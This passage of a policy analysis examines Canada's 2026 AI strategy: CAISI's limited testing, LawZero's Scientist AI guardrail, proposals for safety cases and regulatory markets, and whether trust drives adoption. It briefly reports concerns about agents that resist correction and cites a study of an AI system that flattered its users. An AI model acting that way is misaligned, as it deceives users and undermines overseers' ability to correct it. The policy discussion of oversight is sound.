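| Federal code on generative AI, 2023 | Assess risks, test models and disclose their limits | No |
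| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a plan for managing severe risks | No |
| Paris declaration, 2026 | Allow some independent tests and give early warnings | No |
| Bill C-34 | Meet the chatbot duties and publish safety plans | Not yet |

No Canadian law requires the developer of an advanced model to test it for dangerous abilities, let the government examine it, or report serious incidents that don't involve personal data. Canadians get some indirect protection from laws in the European Union and California that require large developers to assess or disclose severe risks. A company that makes its model safer for Europe will usually sell the same model in Canada. But Ottawa does not enforce those laws and has no right to the reports that companies file under them.

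Mark Carney signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) on 9 November 2026 with five other leaders and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. It covers cyber misuse and loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models. They promise strict compliance with safety standards “established or recognized by competent national authorities”. Canada has no authority with binding standards for advanced models, so this promise means little there. The government could change that by formally recognising a foreign standard, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

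The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed the declaration, and Nichols found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. It could still be useful if the companies that signed share warnings they would otherwise have kept private.

### The Trusted AI Certification

The government does not appear to have published criteria for the certification programme it promised in *AI for All*, chosen who will award the certificates or set a start date.

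The government first has to choose what to certify. It could certify a company's procedures, such as how staff assess risks and handle complaints. This is fairly cheap, and international standards for it already exist. But a company with excellent procedures can still release a bad model, so buyers would learn more from tests of the product itself. AI companies update their products constantly, however. If testing a tutoring program took three months and the company changed the underlying model every two, the certificate would always describe an old version. A workable rule might require a short new test after each major change and let the certifier withdraw the label at any time.

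Certification suits products with a clear purpose, like a tutoring program or a tool that sorts job applications, but not general-purpose models so well, because nobody can test every use. A label on such a model could even do harm if buyers took it as proof that the model was safe for their hospital or bank.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. It is the closest thing Ottawa has to a technical inspector for AI, though it has no inspection powers. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the same abbreviation. The Canadian institute's office is at ISED. The National Research Council carries out projects on government priorities, and CIFAR funds academic research, for instance on how courts should deal with AI-generated evidence.

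CAISI has done its best-known testing jointly with other institutes. In 2025 it worked with institutes from several other countries to test, in different languages, whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The exercise was mainly about testing methods, since small differences in how testers set up an agent can change the result. CAISI does not appear to have published its staff numbers or a full evaluation of a leading model under its own name.

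*AI for All* gives no timeline for spending CAISI's additional $50 million. Over five years, it would come to $10 million a year, enough for 40 people at $250,000 each if CAISI spent none of it on grants or computing. That would be a respectable team, but a small one to keep up with models that change every few months, and CAISI would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

A lack of access to models could limit CAISI more than a lack of money. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but a serious evaluation may need a version without its usual safeguards, or an unreleased model. British testers have had such access since 2024 through agreements with companies. CAISI has no comparable agreement on the public record, and Canada has less bargaining power because its market is smaller.

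Further American restrictions could make matters worse by preventing Canadian evaluators from examining a model that could already affect Canadian networks. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, and Anthropic shut down access to some models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals.

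Working with Britain is a sensible response. On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed a partnership under which their institutes will share information on the risks of advanced AI. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canadian staff could learn a lot from working on British tests. But agreeing only to explore these steps commits neither government to much, and a company could still forbid Britain to share its test results.

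The Paris declaration may help, since its signatories accept some independent testing. The government could ask each company that signed to name CAISI as one of its testers. That would need no new law, and a refusal would show that the company's commitment to independent testing was weak.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

CAISI evaluates models that companies have already built. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in Montréal in June 2025, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain what happens in the world without having goals of its own. Most leading companies train AI agents to achieve goals, and Bengio worries that a very capable agent could develop goals its makers did not intend and resist attempts to correct it.

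Bengio and colleagues described the design in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how likely each one is. An inference system then uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its answers are supposed to reflect uncertainty when several theories fit the evidence, whereas an ordinary chatbot may confidently give one answer.

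Scientist AI could help researchers directly, but its most important use for safety would be as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if that probability was too high. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings on a power grid, and the guardrail has two theories about how the grid works. The first is 90% likely to be right and implies a 1% chance of a blackout. The second is 10% likely to be right and implies a 60% chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would block the change, even though the risk under the more likely theory is only 1%.

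The public results are still mostly theoretical. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues derived limits on the risk of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. Their approach gives extra weight to the more pessimistic of the plausible theories, so in the example it would give more weight to the 60% figure. The mathematics assumes that the true theory is among those considered and that the system can calculate the probabilities well, which is very hard if it has to understand the whole world. LawZero does not appear to have shown a full Scientist AI checking one of the leading commercial agents.

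Critics can object that somebody has to define "harm", since even an exact estimate of how likely a layoff is doesn't settle whether it counts. They can also object that the guardrail must interpret the agent's plans, so it may need to be nearly as capable as the agent, which would be expensive. The guardrail would also make mistakes. If a company's agents took a million actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of them, staff would have 10,000 cases a day to review or ignore.

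A deeper objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask which of 1,000 plans would make the most money, carry out the best one and ask again. Together they would pursue a goal, even though the predictor has no goals of its own. Scientist AI therefore reduces the danger of an AI with its own aims more than the danger of people with bad aims, so LawZero would still have to control who could use it.

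LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors and now has $300 million in Canadian and German backing, according to BetaKit. That is three times CAISI's original and new funding combined. LawZero's approach is speculative, but companies have little commercial reason to try it, which is a good argument for public funding. The investment would be better if the governments required LawZero to publish failed experiments and let outside researchers test the guardrail. Canada should not let Bengio judge the results, because he founded LawZero and chairs the group that advises CAISI.

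### What Bengio would have Ottawa do

Bengio does not expect better technology to be enough. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, he, Gillian Hadfield and many colleagues called on governments to oversee the most capable models before companies release them. Developers would register these models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and give auditors access. They would also have to make a “safety case”, an argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. For exceptionally dangerous models, governments should be ready to license development and restrict what these models may do on their own.

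The safety case would shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. If a new model could find unknown flaws in banking software, a Canadian regulator today would have to show that releasing it broke an existing law. Under the proposal, the developer would have to show that its safeguards worked. To adopt this, Parliament would have to pass a new act and create an agency that could refuse permission. The agency would need many more technical staff than CAISI can afford.

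One objection is that officials cannot easily identify the models that need such treatment. EU law presumes that a model poses wider risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of text fragments it learned from, and by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the limit. Its developer could then make it more capable by giving it better tools and more computing time for each answer. Tests of what a model can do are a better basis for a rule, but they take longer and need skilled staff.

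Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has long argued that fears of AI escaping human control are premature and that strict rules would help large companies shut out competitors. His point about competition deserves attention in Canada, where Cohere would find it harder than Google to pay for a long safety case. His claim that the fears are premature has become less convincing since agents started attacking real networks, although those incidents are still far from a permanent loss of control.

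Canada's size is probably the most serious problem. If Ottawa alone refused to license an American model, the developer could release it everywhere else, and Canadian networks would still be exposed to it. Bengio's answer is international action. He and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, according to BetaKit. In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio also proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several democracies to work on defences against dangerous AI. LawZero's Canadian and German funding is a small step towards such a network. A global regulator would need the United States and China to take part, and neither has signed even the voluntary Paris declaration.

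### What Hadfield would have Ottawa do

Hadfield shares many of Bengio's concerns but has thought more about who would do the regulating. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Under their proposal:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of harm.
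2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve that result and apply for a licence.
3. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the result, and fines them or withdraws their licences if they do not.

Canada's Digital Safety Commission could try this with chatbots. It might require companies to keep the rate at which their chatbots encourage self-harm below one in 10,000 conversations with people in crisis. If a private regulator ran 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. To keep chatbots below the limit, one regulator might redesign its tests every week, while another might monitor real conversations. The commission could compare their results without mastering either method.

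The usual objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad investments partly because the sellers paid them. Hadfield and Clark would rely on the government to police the private regulators, so the government would still need a good deal of expertise. Canada might also have too few customers to support several regulators, unless it recognised ones licensed abroad.

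Regulatory markets work best for harms that happen often enough to measure. No one can run 30,000 realistic trials of an AI system causing a national blackout, and a private regulator could keep a perfect record for years before its first failure. For such risks, the government would have to judge the regulator by its methods, which Hadfield and Clark think governments do badly. Bengio's safety cases fit these risks better, despite their cost.

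In 2023 Hadfield and two co-authors also proposed something much simpler, a national registry of large AI models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained a model, what it could do and how they had tested it, and nobody could legally offer or use an unregistered model. The registry would give CAISI a list of the models in use in Canada, so its staff could decide which ones to ask to test first. It would cost little, and companies that already file similar documents in Europe or California could reuse much of the work. Critics might object that a registry prevents no harm by itself and that thieves would want its contents.

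## Where growth and safety pull against each other

The government denies that safety and growth conflict. In *AI for All*, ISED writes that trust is "not a brake on innovation" and that safeguards let Canada adopt AI faster. The argument has four steps:

1. Laws, testing and secure public systems make AI safer.
2. People who see that AI is safer trust it more.
3. People and businesses that trust AI use it more.
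4. Wider use makes Canada richer, while training and Canadian control spread the gains.

The evidence for the middle steps of this argument is fairly weak. If every step were true, ministers would rarely have to choose between growth and safety, because each safety measure would also help the economy.

### From safety to trust

Most people cannot check whether an AI system is safe, so their trust depends on signals such as laws, labels and news reports. The European Commission's AI Office shares Ottawa's view. Its head, Lucilla Sioli, argues that regulation creates trust, which stimulates innovation, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). But this is the opinion of an official who enforces the EU's AI law, and supporting evidence is harder to find.

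Research is mixed on whether labels raise trust, which matters for the certification programme Ottawa plans. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites studies in which seals on shopping websites raised trust, but also a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. One explanation is that a label helps only when people don't already trust the product.

Honest information can also lower trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. A plain notice that the system was AI made no detectable difference. Warnings about the flattery made people trust the system less and feel less likely to return to it. These effects were small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the warnings did little to reduce the system's influence.

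A good safety policy should sometimes lower people's trust in AI. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a popular chatbot and published it, people ought to trust that chatbot less. A government that judged its safety work by how much people trust AI would have a reason to prefer reassuring labels to frank ones.

### From trust to adoption

ISED calls low literacy and low trust the "binding constraints" on deeper use of AI. A constraint is binding if easing it would increase use, while easing other constraints would change little. ISED cites a study that ranks Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for training and literacy. But the same passage ranks Canada 15th in the world for individual use, at 37%. The rankings may cover different sets of countries, but they suggest that many Canadians use AI without trusting it much.

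The figures for businesses fit ISED's claim even less well. ISED reports that 78% of non-adopting firms do not see how AI benefits their goods or services, and calls this "a translation problem". The number comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) and covers only the two-thirds of businesses that had no plans to use AI in the next year. Of these, 78.1% said AI was not relevant to what they sold. Only 8.1% mentioned privacy or security, and 2.2% mentioned laws that restrict AI.

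ISED's wording implies that these firms are missing something. Some probably are, since 11.3% said they did not know what AI could do. ISED therefore has a better case on literacy than on trust. But other firms may be right that AI has little to offer them yet.

The answers had hardly changed a year later. In July and August 2026, 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI, according to HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook*. Of those, 79.1% called AI irrelevant and 10.8% cited privacy or security. The second group is less than 6% of all businesses, so Canada would still be far short of its 60% target even if better safeguards persuaded all of them to adopt AI.

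A smaller Bank of Canada survey of 314 business leaders in December 2025 had similar results (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026, *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*). About 70% used AI themselves in a typical week, but only 8% said their firms used it significantly in operations. Most of the firms with no plans to adopt AI said it was not useful to them. The leaders were evidently comfortable enough with AI to use it, although they might still have worried about their customers' reactions.

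Trust seems to matter more to firms that are already close to using AI. In Statistics Canada's spring 2026 survey, information and cultural industries used AI the most and were also the most concerned about cybersecurity or privacy, which 30.9% of their firms called a barrier. In health care the figure was 26.4%. Firms with at least 100 employees were more than twice as likely to report this barrier as those with fewer than five. A hospital has to think about leaked patient records before it buys an AI system, a concern that doesn't come up for a small roofing company that has never considered AI.

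European data show the same pattern. Among EU firms that had considered using AI, 54% cited unclear legal consequences as a reason for not using it, 53% cited privacy and only 18% said it was not useful, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, concludes from related figures that most European companies recognise AI's usefulness. That conclusion is too strong if the survey left out firms that had never considered AI, which seems likely. Clearer rules would probably help Canadian hospitals and banks use AI more deeply, but they would lead few of the firms that see no use for AI to adopt it.

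It is still unclear whether regulation itself raises AI adoption. In *Artificial Intelligence: what drives adoption in EU countries?*, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They found that low adoption had become less closely linked to legal, ethical and privacy concerns, and more closely linked to poor data, missing skills and a lack of usefulness. Adoption was lower where digital markets were more strictly regulated, particularly in highly digital industries. But the study's measure of regulation covered competition policy in 2018 rather than AI safety, and the economists call the result only indicative.

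Business use of AI in Canada tripled between 2024 and 2026 without a new AI law. It might have grown faster with one, but the lack of a law was clearly not holding most firms back.

### Who gains from adoption

Cette and colleagues cite economists' estimates that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 2.5% a year to national productivity. At the low end, Canada could meet its adoption target with little effect on national income.

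The gains may also be uneven. In the Bank of Canada survey, 18% of firms expected AI to reduce their staff over the next three years, and 9% expected it to increase their staff. Among firms with at least 20 employees, 10% expected cuts over the next year and 21% over the next three years. An owner who produced the same amount with fewer workers would be better off, but the workers who lost their jobs would be worse off unless they found new ones that paid as well.

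The evidence linking trust to adoption is weak, but that is no reason to neglect safety. Testing whether an AI agent could break into a power company's network is worth doing even though it will not persuade a roofer to buy AI software. The danger in the government's argument is that it makes a safety measure look like a waste of money if it does not increase adoption.

### Two percent of the money

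CAISI's $50 million, which Signal49 calls "comparatively modest", is about 2% of the new money in *AI for All*, whichever total is used. The new sums add up to $2.36 billion, or $2.16 billion if the $200 million health mission consists of the two $100 million health data projects, as DLA Piper reads it. Signal49 puts the total at about $2.3 billion.

The government also spends on safety outside CAISI. ISED promises to renew funding for AI standards and create a certification programme, and it praises LawZero's safety research, but it gives no sums for any of the three. The table therefore assumes $10 million for standards, slightly more than the 2021 budget provided; $25 million for certification, which is a guess; and either half or all of LawZero's $300 million, since part of it comes from Germany.

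| What counts as safety | Safety money | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI only | $50 million | $2.30 billion | 2.2% |
| CAISI, standards and certification | $85 million | $2.34 billion | 3.6% |
| The same, with half of LawZero's money | $235 million | $2.49 billion | 9.5% |
| The same, with all of LawZero's money | $385 million | $2.64 billion | 14.6% |
| With half of LawZero's money, and Cohere's $1.6 billion added to the total | $235 million | $4.09 billion | 5.8% |

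Including LawZero changes the share the most, but counting it is generous because its approach is still speculative and ISED describes it alongside Cohere in the strategy's section on Canadian champions. If LawZero counts even though the strategy states no amount for it, it seems fair to count the federal investment in Cohere too.

Spending is a poor measure of priorities, because growth policies often need expensive equipment and safety policies often do not. At the cost per megawatt of Bell's planned data centre in Saskatchewan, CAISI's $50 million would pay for little more than one megawatt of capacity.

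Laws cost the government particularly little because companies pay most of the compliance costs. Suppose Parliament required 20 developers to test their models, and each spent $3 million a year on it. A regulator with 60 staff might cost taxpayers $15 million a year, but the law would produce $60 million of safety work annually. The threat of regulation can also lead companies to spend more on safety. Studies reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describe current and expected rules as a powerful way for employees to get funding for responsible AI work at their companies.

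It is more useful to ask what developers must do, who checks them and what happens if they refuse. The pending bills on privacy and online safety would improve Canada's rules for chatbots and personal data, but a larger budget for CAISI would create no duties for developers of the most capable models.

### Targets for growth, actions for safety

The growth targets have numbers, and most have dates, such as 60% adoption by 2034. ISED lists ten key actions under the pillar about protecting Canadians, but only one has a number, CAISI's $50 million, and none has a date. The government can therefore claim to have kept a promise to "work on AI transparency" once any work has begun.

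Part of the reason is practical. Statistics Canada can ask firms whether they use AI, but nobody can count the accidents that a safety test prevented. The government could still measure whether it does the things most likely to prevent them. One possible target is:

*By the end of 2028, CAISI will test at least 80% of the most capable AI models offered in Canada within 30 days of their release, and publish its main findings within 90 days.*

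CAISI would first have to publish a list of the models that count toward the target, so that it could not leave out the difficult ones later. If the list had 25 models in a year, CAISI would have to test 20. At $400,000 each, the tests would cost $8 million, which is most of a year's new money if the government spreads the funding over five years. The target would also reveal when CAISI lacked access to models. If developers refused to cooperate and CAISI tested only eight, ministers would have to explain the failure or ask Parliament for legal powers.

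This target would count tests rather than harm, so the government would need others beside it.

| Aim | Possible target | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Help victims of sexual deepfakes quickly | Platforms remove 90% within 24 hours of a complaint by 2028 | Platforms might remove lawful images too |
| Make federal AI more reliable | Every high-impact system has a published, independently checked error rate by 2028 | Departments might rate systems as lower impact |
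| Learn about accidents early | Developers report 90% of serious incidents within 72 hours by 2029 | Companies might define "serious" narrowly |

A target for fewer reported incidents would be a mistake. If reports rose from 40 to 120 in the year after reporting became compulsory, the most likely explanation would be that companies were disclosing incidents they would previously have kept quiet about.

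### Duties that would also bind Cohere

Suppose the government proposed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. If the law covered Cohere's models, it would raise costs for a company in which taxpayers own shares.

The best argument for including Cohere is that a flaw does the same damage whoever built the model. Cohere sells to banks and defence companies, where a failure could be particularly serious. An exemption would look like favouritism towards the government's own investment, and foreign competitors would probably complain. The extra cost might be fairly small, because Cohere plans a second headquarters in Berlin and the EU's rules already cover general-purpose models. Canada could accept the documents Cohere prepares for the EU.

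The case against the duties is that they could mainly restrain Canada's own leading AI developer. Compliance would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and reporting cost $10 million a year, a developer with $300 million in revenue would spend 3.3% of it, and one with $300 billion would spend 0.003%. Enforcement could also be uneven, because Canada can easily fine a company based in Toronto, but an American developer might delay its model's release in Canada or argue that the law did not apply to it.

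According to DLA Piper, critics in Canada's technology sector thought that the failed AI and Data Act could be stricter than the EU's AI Act, and that a middle power trying to attract AI companies could not risk this. IEDM (2026), a Montréal think tank, argues that AI regulation also creates legal uncertainty for entrepreneurs. Events in the EU give this argument some support. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying part of its AI Act from August 2026 to the end of 2027, so a company that had prepared for the first date might have spent money too early.

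The case for the duties is stronger as long as they stay close to the EU's rules and depend on what a model can do, not on who owns it. Their cost is a reason to help small developers pay for tests rather than exempt them. A duty that no other country imposed would be much harder to justify, because Cohere would bear the cost while its foreign rivals might avoid it. The officials who manage the government's shares in Cohere should not help write any of these duties.

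### Launching before the tests are finished

A second conflict could arise in public services. Suppose a department has an AI tool that would cut the wait for employment insurance from six weeks to four. Evaluators need another six months to finish testing it, and 100,000 people will apply in that time.

The case for launching now is that delay also harms people. If the launch waited for the evaluators, applicants would spend a total of 200,000 extra weeks without benefits. A flaw in the tool that delayed 5% of claims by 12 weeks would add 60,000 weeks, so launching immediately would save time overall even if the flaw were certain.

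But a total doesn't show who is harmed. The flaw would leave 5,000 people without benefits for 12 more weeks, and some could lose their homes. Those affected might well be people with irregular work, whose claims the software treats as unusual. Without an evaluation, the department might not notice the pattern for months. Ottawa made a similar mistake with ordinary software in 2016, when it launched the Phoenix pay system after cancelling a pilot, and federal employees suffered pay errors for years.

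A staged launch would avoid much of this conflict. The department could use the tool for a random 5% of claims and compare them with the rest. If the flaw existed, it would affect about 250 people instead of 5,000, and officers could pay them while engineers fixed the tool. Most applicants would keep waiting, so the department should expand the trial as soon as the early results are good. It should also decide in advance what error rate would end the trial, because managers who have already announced a success will find it hard to withdraw the tool.

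A small trial does not help much if a single mistake could be disastrous. An AI agent that controls an electricity network could cause a blackout on its first day, so evaluators should finish testing it before it gets control.

### What critics say the strategy neglects

Criticism of the strategy's balance began the day it launched. Bea Bruske, president of the Canadian Labour Congress, welcomed the government's attention to AI but called for stronger laws, independent oversight and protection against surveillance (Baxter, 2026, *Quick Quotes*). Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party, was harsher, objecting that the government wants a huge increase in adoption "with no concern for the consequences this will have for workers" (Phan Nay, 2026, *Canada’s AI Gamble Faces A Worker Backlash*).

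Lewis overstates this, since the strategy includes training and job placements. But DLA Piper found no mention of possible layoffs in it, and no new severance or retraining rules for companies that replace workers with AI. ISED's main evidence that AI can be good for workers is an OECD survey of manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, in which 80% said that AI had improved their performance. People who kept their jobs and use AI at work are more likely to answer favourably than people who lost their jobs to it.

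NUPGE wants the missing laws in place before governments feed people's health records into new systems, because later rules cannot undo a leak. It also wants public ownership of the most sensitive AI systems and data centres, since a foreign company can buy a private Canadian one. Public ownership would secure control more firmly than a contract, but it would leave taxpayers with far more of the cost.

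Academics such as Scassa have focused on enforcement, especially the lack of laws to back certification and audits. Other experts cited by DLA Piper complain of missing timelines and performance measures, and say it is unclear who in government is accountable for results. They also point out that every other major Canadian industry, from forestry to banking, is regulated. DLA Piper adds that the strategy does not discuss police use of AI, such as facial recognition.

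Some of the criticism came from business. Melissa Robertson of the Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada said that trust "cannot be a policy objective on its own" and requires clear accountability. The Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, worried that the strategy lacked a focused plan to help firms grow, the opposite of the unions' concern.

The government says it promotes adoption so that the benefits do not go only to a few. In BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), Evan Solomon compared access to AI with rural broadband and public broadcasting, and said the government should also "try to mitigate the risks for everybody". The government has a good answer to the complaint about missing legislation, because it introduced its online safety and privacy bills within two weeks of the strategy. It also set up the labour council that unions now sit on, but neither step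 gives workers the legal protections the unions want.

The reply is weaker on the environment. ISED promises "robust environmental standards" for new data centres, but the strategy contains none, and the principles that followed in September do not appear to limit emissions from gas-fired power.
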